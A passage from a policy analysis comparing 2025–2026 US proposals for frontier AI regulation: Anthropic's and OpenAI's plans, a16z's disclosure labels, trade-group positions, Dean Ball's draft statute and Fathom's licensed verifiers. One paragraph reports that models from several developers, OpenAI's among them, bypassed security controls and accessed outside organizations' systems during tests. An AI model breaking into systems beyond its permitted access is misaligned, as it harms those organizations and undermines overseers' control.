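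Birch, which cut its promised tests short and lied about it, would face penalties without the 30 days to correct the violation, and an evaluator with access to its unredacted documents might well catch it. If Birch had admitted the change, it is less clear whether it would be penalized. The proposal requires developers to follow their frameworks, but failing to follow one does not appear among the four violations or among the failures for which it lists civil penalties. Cedar publishes nothing, so its next model could be barred until Cedar complied. It could no longer comply just by copying Alder's documents, because it would also need an evaluator's review.

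Employees who report problems, such as an engineer who knows that a test was skipped, gain the most from Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. It asks for an express ban on retaliation against people who report in good faith to the agency or other appropriate authorities, so they would no longer have to find an existing statute that protects them. The anonymous internal channel would accept concerns about serious risks to public safety as well as about compliance.

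### Reactions

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Anthropic's ideas went "far beyond" anything under serious consideration in Washington. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that President Trump's June executive order called on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step but wanted the testing to be mandatory. Axios also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance.

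That took less than a day. On 11 June David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeated on X his charge that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. Newcomer's *David Sacks warning about Anthropic*, a newsletter article that reproduces the post, summarizes the argument: regulation would make the current large developers government-approved winners and keep new models from competing. Sacks was still pressing the point in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported his view that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily comply with, at the expense of start-ups and open-source models. (The DMV is the state office where Americans queue for driving licences.)

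The charge is hard to sustain for ordinary start-ups, because they fall below both cutoffs and would have no obligations. It is stronger for a well-funded newcomer, which would need an evaluator, a full security programme and two risk reports a year while still looking for customers. Developers that publish their weights have a separate reason to object, because they can't easily undo a release if an agency later orders them to restrict it.

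Later in June, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to its most advanced models, and the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Sacks also objected to these restrictions, warning in a post quoted by Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* accused Anthropic of stoking fears about AI but also called the government's action rushed, opaque and legally dubious. It suggested that Anthropic might still benefit, because the industry now wanted a more predictable process. Anthropic's framework would provide one through listed violations, equal treatment and court review. The framework therefore looks less extreme when compared with the government's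 actions in June than when compared with the voluntary order.

OpenAI published its own plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called the two plans "sharply different" on whether anyone can stop a deployment, because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot do so.

Safety advocates made the opposite complaint to Sacks's. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had welcomed the July 2025 text, wrote after the June events that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* contends that the three leading developers had each retreated from or circumvented their own commitments in the previous two years. ARI wants the government to set the standards and to provide the independent checks itself until a private market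 for them develops. ARI is not hostile to Anthropic, since the paper's passage on state law repeats much of Anthropic's wording, and Amodei's essay thanks Brad Carson, who has led the group, for comments on drafts.

ARI is right about the framework's firm recommendations, which would require developers to test, publish and submit to review but not to reach a given level of safety. The optional blocking power comes closer to requiring one, since an agency could act against a model that posed a significant catastrophic risk after safeguards. But Anthropic does not define "significant", and the developer and an evaluator it may have picked would make that judgement.

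### From release to training

By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive had gone beyond the June proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave an early outline for legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of development.

The main change is that these rules would apply before release. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, developers would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, and evaluators would have access similar to employees'. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and the authorities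 could block training as well as deployment if capabilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not improved to match. This would address much of the timing problem in the June framework, where the agency mostly acts on models already in use.

Anthropic took some steps voluntarily. It paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to InfoCom, it also postponed the first stage of training for its next advanced model from November to January. It plans to try out the waiting period on itself, but for only 14 days, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

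## What have OpenAI, other developers, investors and trade groups proposed?

Anthropic asked for a legal duty to disclose in 2025 and has since added to its proposal. In March 2025 OpenAI wanted a voluntary arrangement with the federal government and relief from state laws, but by September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has proposed that developers disclose only basic facts about a model. The trade groups have mostly asked for a single national policy without specifying what a developer would have to do.

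### OpenAI in 2025: voluntary testing

In early 2025, the White House asked for comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's reply of 13 March, its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025) proposed a partnership with the Commerce Department that AI companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about new capabilities and risks, offer secure federal premises for testing, compare American models with foreign ones, and coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models.

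Companies that joined would receive classified intelligence on threats, easier access to government contracts and protection for any information they shared. They would also be protected from liability, including from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane gave SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, as an example of such a rule.

This plan would not have required any developer to publish a safety framework or test results, and a developer that left the partnership would have lost the benefits without breaking any law. Fortune (2025) noted that most leading companies, including OpenAI, had already agreed to government testing under President Biden, so the new part was mainly what they would get in return. The plan's only binding rule restricted the states, and Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that this would take an act of Congress.

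By August, California's legislature was considering SB 53. In Lehane's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), a letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had either signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had agreed to work with CAISI on evaluations, so it would have met both conditions.

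Lehane wanted to avoid duplicate requirements. He also argued that federal bodies could run tests that no state could, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He was right about testing, but SB 53 is about disclosure, and an agreement with CAISI would not necessarily make anything public. Cedar, the imaginary developer that publishes nothing, could have satisfied California by signing one. The European code demanded more, but a developer could have chosen the CAISI agreement instead.

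SB 53, which Newsom signed seven weeks later, lets developers follow a federal rule in place of the state's only for incident reporting. The letter was still a small move towards regulation compared with March, because OpenAI now accepted that a developer might have state duties, provided that it could meet them through commitments it had made elsewhere.

### OpenAI in 2026: legal duties

The larger change came with OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which the company released in early June. OpenAI now treated the California and New York laws and the Illinois bill as the foundation for a federal law. It calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states work out a common set of rules and Congress then adopts them. In the blueprint, it proposed that developers should have to:

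- evaluate their models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), and explain why any remaining risk is under control;
- publish a safety framework and transparency reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets;
- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large, to check that they comply with the law and follow their own framework;
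- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models;
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.

The law would also protect employees who report credible concerns about severe risks, even if nobody had broken a law or a promise.

OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that fail in these duties, but it does not specify a penalty amount or an enforcing agency. It has largely reversed its position on liability. In 2025 it wanted liability protection for companies that joined the partnership. The blueprint instead opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms, though that wording leaves room for narrower ones.

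The blueprint also turns the voluntary testing of 2025 into a legal requirement, which would work as follows:

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it money, staff and access to classified computing.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, developers must submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release.
3. CAISI tests the model and its safeguards within a period fixed by statute, and recommends changes.
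4. The developer decides whether to release the model. It must publish the findings and explain how it responded.
5. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's plan is stricter than Anthropic's June framework about when the government examines a model, but it gives the government less power to act on what it finds. For example, if CAISI found that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, the government would learn this under OpenAI's plan before the public could use the model. But the developer could reject the recommended safeguards and release the model anyway, as long as it published the finding and its reply. The developer would have to judge the risks of bad publicity and lawsuits for itself.

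The deadline is another weak point. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, since an understaffed agency would often miss the deadline. The institute's fuller commentary describes the blueprint, which looks like a list of duties, as a sequence of steps with "unstated prerequisites". OpenAI admits that CAISI needs building up before testing becomes mandatory but sets no date for this. Congress could therefore pass the requirement and never fund the agency well enough to trigger it.

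A rule on government purchasing might make up for some of this by barring federal agencies from buying frontier systems that had not been through a recognized safety evaluation. A model released after a missed deadline would presumably still count as unevaluated, so a developer that wanted government customers would have a reason to wait for CAISI to finish.

OpenAI separates the yearly audit from what it calls an independent technical assessment. An auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and the law. Technical assessors certified by CAISI would examine the models and safeguards themselves, including powerful models used only inside the company. They would report their findings to CAISI, and OpenAI does not propose publishing them. The Institute for Security and Technology doubted whether it was worth creating a private assessment industry for roughly five frontier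 laboratories, when government assessors might be faster and more independent. The same objection applies to Anthropic's plan for independent evaluators.

### From the blueprint to the September call

In July, OpenAI mainly wanted to keep states from adding too many requirements. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) summarized the common core of state law as a safety framework with public risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned of "policy creep" beyond these and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

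About five weeks later, OpenAI asked California to add a notification rule to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). The rule would require a developer to promptly notify another organization in writing if, during development or evaluation, a model bypassed that organization's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. The blueprint would not have covered such incidents because its incident reports concerned deployed models. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that by September, models from several developers, including OpenAI, had accessed outside systems during tests.

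Fortune cited an expert who accepted that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but also raised the possibility of a regulatory "moat" against competitors. The notice rule itself would do little to keep competitors out, because it would place no burden on a developer until one of its models broke into someone else's systems, and the companies most likely to have to give notice are those running the most capable models in the most demanding tests.

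On 9 September, OpenAI publicly called for mandatory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". He referred to the blueprint for most of the content, so the call departed less from OpenAI's June position than the headlines suggested, though it did add some duties.

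The most important proposal would require developers to monitor for models pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established limits, and to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". Unlike a disclosure rule, this would require the safeguards to work, if Congress or an agency defined "effective". Lehane did not define it.

Lehane also wanted governments to set shared safety thresholds for when AI development should slow or stop. He did not say who would decide that a model had reached a threshold, or whether anyone could then order its developer to stop. OpenAI therefore accepted a public limit on development in principle, but its detailed blueprint does not let CAISI block a release and leaves that decision to the company.

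The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable models, not to start-ups or to researchers working far from the frontier. The term "capability-based" suggests that coverage should depend on what a model can do, not only on how much computing power went into it, but OpenAI has not proposed a test for this. It also opposed using frontier rules to restrict models with openly available weights, saying that most of them compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier.

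On the same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that were waiting for Newsom's decision. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would register AI auditors and regulate their independence. The other two concern chatbots for children and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane conceded that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He still preferred federal assessment rules and had warned states against technical reviews two months earlier, but he now supported a state system for choosing the reviewers.

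Together, the 2026 papers propose making testing, auditing, reporting and monitoring mandatory rather than voluntary. Congress would still have to decide which companies the law covers, how serious an incident must be to require reporting, and how large the penalties are.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google responded to the same White House consultation as OpenAI in March 2025. In its summary of the response, Google calls for "a risk-based approach to AI applications based on existing regulations" and for federal law to replace state rules on frontier development. Fortune reported that Google also requested a "unified national framework for frontier AI models", with a focus on national security. These phrases don't specify what a developer would have to test or publish.

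In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a paper that Lehane welcomed in his discussion of international standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently proposed an American-led international forum that would set standards and analyse capabilities and risks. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology.

The positions of Microsoft, Meta and xAI on federal disclosure duties are harder to establish. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, a roundup of submissions to the 2025 consultation, found that companies commonly asked for infrastructure investment, open innovation and consistent rules instead of differing state laws. None of those requests would require developers to disclose risks, although individual companies may have asked for more. A duty to publish a safety framework would probably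 have changed little for Google and Microsoft, since both had one by July 2025, but it might have changed more for xAI, which apparently disclosed less.

### Andreessen Horowitz's basic facts

Andreessen Horowitz, often written a16z, invests in technology start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". Its plan for Congress came out in late 2025, when, as The Daily Upside noted, politicians of both parties were resisting attempts to curtail state AI laws. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* has nine parts, on subjects from child safety to energy. For the part on transparency, the firm takes nutrition labels as its model. It suggests that Congress require the developer of a base model, the underlying model on which others build products, to disclose:

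- who built the model;
- when it came out and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or licence.

Developers of less powerful models would be exempt, and nobody would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights. The firm does not specify a penalty or an agency to enforce the standard.

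These facts describe the product to a customer. A risk disclosure covers what someone could do with the model, or what the model might do on its own, and how the developer found out. Birch, the imaginary developer that promised six weeks of biology tests and stopped after two, might state on its label that it released the model in May, trained it on data up to January, and offers it in forty languages for text and images under a commercial licence. Even if all of this were true, a reader wouldn't know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Birch also couldn't get into trouble for lying about its tests, because the label doesn't require any information about them.

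Most developers would publish nearly all of this anyway, because customers need it to decide whether a model suits them. The label might still help by putting the facts in one place.

The firm's plan for severe risks relies mainly on the government to discover them. Under one option in the roadmap, Congress would direct a federal technical office to test models for national security capabilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human control. The firm doesn't say whether developers would have to give that office access to their models before release, or whether the public would see the results. The firm also wants exceptions to antitrust law so that AI companies can share information about criminals who misuse their models.

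The firm argues, in part, that AI adds no new net risk in cybersecurity because it helps defenders as well as attackers. In the same passage, it accepts that AI could let many more groups carry out attacks that only the most sophisticated can manage today. Both claims could be true only if defenders gained at least as much as attackers, and as quickly. A hospital that takes months to install a security update may not keep up. The argument also does not cover biological weapons, where a model's help to a vaccine laboratory would come much too late for the first victims.

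Andreessen Horowitz has a legal reason for keeping the list short. The Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak, and the firm argues that a disclosure rule may be invalid if it demands information that is controversial, not factual or too burdensome to provide. A release date is factual, uncontroversial and easy to provide. In *AI Model Facts*, an article on the firm's website, Perault contrasts such facts with proposed rules on safety testing procedures and predictions about "speculative harms".

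The legal argument is stronger against some risk disclosures than others. A system card that says a model answered 38 of 50 virology questions correctly reports a fact, even if an unwelcome one. A court might be more reluctant to let the government compel a statement that the remaining risk of a catastrophe is low, because that is a judgement. Anthropic's risk reports of June 2026 would include such judgements.

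The firm also objects to the cost. In April 2025, it called complying with disclosure mandates "extraordinarily expensive" for start-ups and complained that they could face penalties for mistakes, according to Axios (2025). This worry was reasonable for the bills then in circulation, some of which covered training data and warning labels for many kinds of AI product. It applies much less to SB 53, whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption the firm proposes depends on how powerful the model is, so a small company with a frontier model would also have to fill in the label, but it could do so in an afternoon.

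### The trade groups

A trade group's public position is often whatever all its members can accept, and CCIA's members include both Google and Meta. In October 2025, CCIA told the White House science office in *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) that existing laws could deal with most problems involving AI, such as discrimination and consumer safety, and that new rules should address the limited cases where AI raises a unique problem. CCIA didn't say whether catastrophic risk was one of those cases, and it proposed no duty to publish, test or report.

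At the time, CCIA had not identified any regulation in force that was harming AI development. It complained about proposed federal rules and the growing number of state laws. California's privacy agency had considered requiring risk assessments for all AI training, but settled on requiring them only for systems that make significant decisions about consumers, which CCIA called "more reasonable." CCIA's preference for rules tied to a particular use suggests it would not favor laws like SB 53, which regulate a general-purpose model before anyone knows all its uses.

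CCIA's most original suggestion was to require agencies to review regulations continually to see whether they were having the intended effect, much as companies review their processes under the ISO 9000 quality standards. This would suit rules on a fast-changing technology.

The group's standing position on liability would matter more in practice. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, CCIA says the law should not hold developers liable for the harmful actions of users. If someone made a nerve agent with a model's help, the developer might escape liability no matter how carelessly it had tested the model. Yet CCIA also wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which could well be the developer here.

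By March 2026, CCIA was warning Congress against an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" (CCIA, 2026). That phrase could fit a law limited to a few frontier developers, but the group did not say so. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA was not among the nine organizations a sponsor's office quoted when it circulated praise for the FRONTIER Act in July, though this does not show that CCIA opposed the bill.

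TechNet, a network of technology chief executives, went somewhat further. In its March 2025 submission, it called for an "incremental" approach in which any new regulation would build on voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that TechNet also asked for tax credits, grants and other incentives to reward responsible use of AI. Companies that ignored the standards would have lost only these incentives.

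In April 2026, TechNet's federal policy director told Bloomberg Government that its members supported federal transparency regulations that build public trust and speed up innovation (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). In response to the FRONTIER Act's introduction in July, TechNet said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks and called the sponsors' earlier draft "a constructive starting point". In these statements, TechNet accepts the need for federal rules but doesn't commit its members to an outside audit or to publishing any particular test result.

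The Information Technology Industry Council, which also represents large technology firms, was no more specific. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted its praise for a federal AI bill in June and its call for a national standard that "enables responsible AI development". Almost any company could support that wording, whether or not it favored compulsory safety reports.

The table compares the texts that contain enough detail.

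| | Who would be covered | What would be published | Who would check | Penalty | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Companies that chose to join | Nothing required | Federal government, through testing | None | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Frontier developers under California law | Whatever the European code or federal agreement required | The EU's AI Office or a federal agency | None proposed | Voluntary to sign, but signing would satisfy binding state rules |
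| OpenAI, June to September 2026 | A handful of frontier developers; no threshold given | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Yearly auditor, certified assessors and CAISI | "Enforceable consequences", no amounts | Binding, but the developer decides on release |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Developers of base models, except less powerful ones | Five sets of basic facts | Nobody named for the facts; a federal office might test for security risks | None stated | Binding disclosure of the facts |
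| CCIA | No new category of developer | Nothing specified | Agencies that enforce existing laws | Those in existing laws | No new binding duty |
| TechNet | Not specified; focus on high-risk uses and national security | Not specified | Not specified; NIST would write standards | None stated | Voluntary standards in 2025; support for federal rules in 2026 |

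## What have think tanks drafted?

The most complete think-tank text is a draft statute by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump administration in 2025. It would require AI companies to publish more about their models and, in return, pause some kinds of state law for three years. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was once a fellow, promotes a more ambitious design, in which the government licenses private bodies to verify that AI systems are safe enough. Other institutes have mostly written conditions and amendments for others' bills.

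### Dean Ball's exchange

Dean Ball published his draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* soon after California enacted SB 53. The draft has definitions, deadlines and an enforcing agency, so a member of Congress could have introduced it almost unchanged.

Under Ball's draft, a company that has spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over three years must publish a safety framework. Anthropic's example cutoff in July 2025 was $1 billion in one year, so Ball's draft would cover smaller developers. The draft has no revenue test. Ball gave his reasons in *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligent system, and Ball thinks the public should know how it handles the risks.

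The framework must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and criteria for stopping training or deployment. Anthropic's July 2025 outline did not require stopping criteria. Alder, the imaginary developer that tests each model for an afternoon, would have to name a result that would make it stop, but it could choose one that its brief test would never produce.

The draft doesn't require a system card. It defines critical safety incidents broadly, including the theft of unreleased model weights, but leaves each developer to specify in its framework whom it will notify and when. It also doesn't expressly require developers to follow their frameworks, though the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the law, could probably treat a failure to do so as deception, as it has with violations of privacy policies.

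A second duty would be to publish a model specification, a document describing how a developer intends its models to behave. The specification would list the rules that no user can override, explain how the model resolves conflicting instructions, and describe the protections for children. The duty would apply to developers that have 25 million monthly users in the United States and products that children might foreseeably use. It would also apply to developers of any size whose language models are made mainly for children.

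In return, for three years no state could impose new obligations on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure. The disclosure category would probably include state rules like SB 53's. The pause would then expire, but the federal disclosure duties would continue.

Ball called disclosure about as modest a requirement as one could hope for in exchange for three years of preemption, since many large developers already wrote both kinds of document. The exchange was also meant to win Democratic votes. LawAI calculated before the 2026 midterm elections that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a new moratorium outside the budget process, so they would have to offer something in return.

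The bargain is somewhat uneven because Congress would replace state disclosure rules with federal ones, but the draft contains no federal rule on pricing or discrimination. Ball responds that existing laws would still apply. If a landlord's AI system unfairly rejected a tenant, for example, the tenant could still sue under civil rights law, and the state could still regulate how landlords use such systems. But for three years the state could not require the developer to test the model for bias before release.

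Ball accepted that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules, and that no such agreement existed for AI. He argued for a pause because states might otherwise regulate too early or regulate the wrong things. *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published by From the New World, presents an earlier draft bill he co-wrote to override state laws like California's failed SB 1047.

### How Fathom's verifiers would work

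In the months before his government job, Ball worked out a different system, in which private bodies would certify AI developers under government supervision (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). He drew heavily on "regulatory markets", an idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Fathom has turned the approach into model legislation and calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

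Its central principle is that the company building a system, the body testing it and the authority setting the standard should be separate. The government specifies the result it wants, and the verifiers compete to find good ways of checking for it. Suppose that Birch, the imaginary developer that cut its biology tests short, hires a verifier called Heron:

1. The government sets the outcome. Here, a model must not give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen.
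2. Heron applies for a licence. It has to show that it has the expertise to test for this and is independent of the industry.
3. Birch compares Heron's methods and price with those of other licensed verifiers, and hires it.
4. Heron tests the model itself. It might ask untrained volunteers to plan an experiment with and without the model's help. A rival verifier might use other AI systems to question the model thousands of times.
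5. If the model passes, Heron certifies it. If not, Birch has to improve the model or its safeguards. Heron checks again periodically and can withdraw the certificate.
6. If a novice later uses the certified model to make a pathogen, the government investigates Heron and can revoke its licence.

A compliance auditor would check only whether Birch and Alder had kept their promises. Heron would focus more on whether either company's model helps novices. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares this approach to crash-testing a car rather than auditing its manufacturer's paperwork.

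The two versions differ slightly on when Heron would lose its licence. Ball would revoke it for negligence, such as ignoring a client's breaches. Fathom, in its statement welcoming the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to revoke a licence when the verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom's test is closer to judging Heron by results, although a careful verifier could still miss something.

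Under Ball's design, revoking Heron's licence would also remove the legal protection of every other developer it had certified. This is meant to give developers a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lenient, since they could lose their protection because of another client's disaster. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct.

Judging verifiers by results works best for common harms. If certified chatbots keep helping fraudsters, the government will learn within months which verifiers are doing poor work. But a catastrophe might not happen for years even if every verifier were careless, and revoking a licence afterwards would not help the victims. For the gravest risks, the government would therefore also have to inspect the verifiers' methods, which requires some of the expertise it was supposed to get from the private sector.

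### From voluntary certificates to a legal duty

Ball's system was voluntary, and it encouraged developers to join by protecting them from lawsuits. If a customer misused a certified model to hurt someone, the victim could not sue the developer in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compared AI developers with telephone companies, which don't compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone. He also worried that juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards.

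The comparison is weaker for rare but terrible misuse, because a telephone company can't test its network beforehand for the ability to design a pathogen. Ball suggested that legislators could limit the protection to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. He had changed his mind about the courts by the time he wrote his draft statute, which leaves liability to them and offers developers no such protection.

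Fathom also began with a voluntary scheme. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, written during the moratorium debate of summer 2025, presented the scheme as an alternative to both a ban on state laws and a patchwork of them. States could run their own schemes and recognize one another's certificates. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was looking for more state legislators to introduce bills that would give participating companies some legal immunity.

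By mid-2026, Fathom thought participation should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. The FRONTIER Act adopted mandatory verification for the very largest developers.

State versions have offered developers less than Fathom first suggested. California's SB 813 originally gave civil immunity for harms caused by certified models, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains. The version the legislature passed on 30 August 2026 directs the state to set up a system for designating verifiers, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Virginia ordered a study, and Connecticut approved a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect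 it.

### Who funds the idea

Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers. In that statement, it doesn't name the philanthropists or disclose whether they hold shares in AI companies.

Fathom also funds others who want outside checks on AI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists Fathom among the funders of AVERI, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage. Other funders include Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy that supports AI safety work, and the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably benefit if audits became common. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, but not from executives.

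The people promoting the model are also closely connected. Ball was a fellow at both Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation when he wrote his private governance paper, and Hadfield refers to "my colleagues at Fathom". Support from Ball, Hadfield and Fathom therefore shouldn't count as three independent endorsements. The design isn't wholly independent of industry either, because Clark's company would be among the first that verifiers examined. Ball disclosed that connection in his paper.

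### Can a verifier be strict with its own client?

Birch picks and pays its verifier, Heron, and can hire someone else next year. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that LawAI republished, identifies this as the design's key flaw, because a verifier may earn more by being lenient. In *Congress Should Do Something*, LawAI researcher Bullock (2026) expects the same problem with the audits in Illinois's new law. He thinks auditors there will compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

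Supporters of the model reply that a licence changes the incentives, because a verifier that certifies anything for a fee could lose its whole business. Ball would add rules on staff, such as requiring them to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many can come from the industry. Bullock also thinks licensing could work if a federal agency wrote detailed rules on conflicts of interest, funding and the minimum content of an audit. He criticises Illinois for lacking the capacity to do this.

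Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that verifiers will want to protect their reputations, because no developer will want one that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more than its rivals. But a verifier may be slow and expensive because it is thorough, so competition for developers' business could just as easily lower standards. Ball's collective penalty would counteract this only where developers have legal protection to lose. If verification is compulsory and brings no such protection, Birch risks little more than having to find another verifier if it chooses a lax one.

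For *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom interviewed people who assess AI systems for a living. One said that being paid by clients would always make assessors look less impartial. Fathom found no agreed rules on independence and no reliable way for a buyer to tell who was qualified. It proposes borrowing from financial auditing, with professional codes and accrediting bodies that supervise the verifiers. Those protections took decades to develop in finance, and some came only after scandals such as Enron.

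Another difficulty is that verifiers, like OpenAI's assessors, would have few possible clients. If Heron verified three of the roughly five frontier laboratories, the government might hesitate to revoke Heron's licence, because three developers would need a new verifier at once. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary scheme better than the compulsory one, and it considers it an open question whether there should be several verifiers or one.

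CAISI could do the work instead. Hadfield responded to this alternative in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She wrote that adequate tests don't exist yet, that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that a licensed market would attract money and talent to the problem. This is a good argument for paying more people to develop tests, though a government could also do that through grants. The lack of tests is also a problem for the licensing model itself, because Heron can't reliably certify an outcome that nobody knows how to measure.

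BSA, a software trade group, made a related objection to SB 813 in August 2026. It warned that official verifiers might entrench particular methods before the field matured, and it wanted legislators to decide first where verification was needed.

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Unlike a verifier, an insurer that misjudged a model would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to be strict. But insurers have been withdrawing from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It recommends preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers, and it also recommends that governments license IVOs. Insurers might therefore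 need to rely on verifiers before an insurance requirement could replace verification.

### Amendments and conditions from other institutes

The Foundation for American Innovation supports preemption if it comes with federal rules. *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress*, which it published in March 2026, described this position as the consensus that had followed the moratorium debate. King's later essay supports the FRONTIER Act and proposes changes to its definitions. The bill requires verification only for developers that pass both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and avoid verification because it had no sales. King would make either threshold sufficient. He would also let the government lower the computing threshold for a frontier model, which the bill allows it only to raise, and include models that score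 high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Bullock proposed amendments to the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft let auditors judge a developer's precautions but did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found them inadequate. Bullock wanted an explicit enforcement power for such cases, protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law, and narrower preemption. He still considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, largely because the government would need years to build the necessary expertise and should start soon.

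The Abundance Institute supports the administration's plan. Its head of AI policy, Chilson, urged Congress in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* to turn the White House's four-page framework into law, arguing that the alternative was more fragmentation between states.

ARI opposes any preemption of state frontier laws unless the federal bill meets its minimum conditions. Unlike Fathom, it wants the government's own checks to come first. Private verifiers could take over gradually, but only with the government's approval, and the government would keep the power to step in if they failed. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* applies this position to the bill as introduced in July 2026 and objects that its limits on state law would have taken effect immediately, while the verification market would take years to set up.

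## Which parts of the drafts reached bills in Congress?

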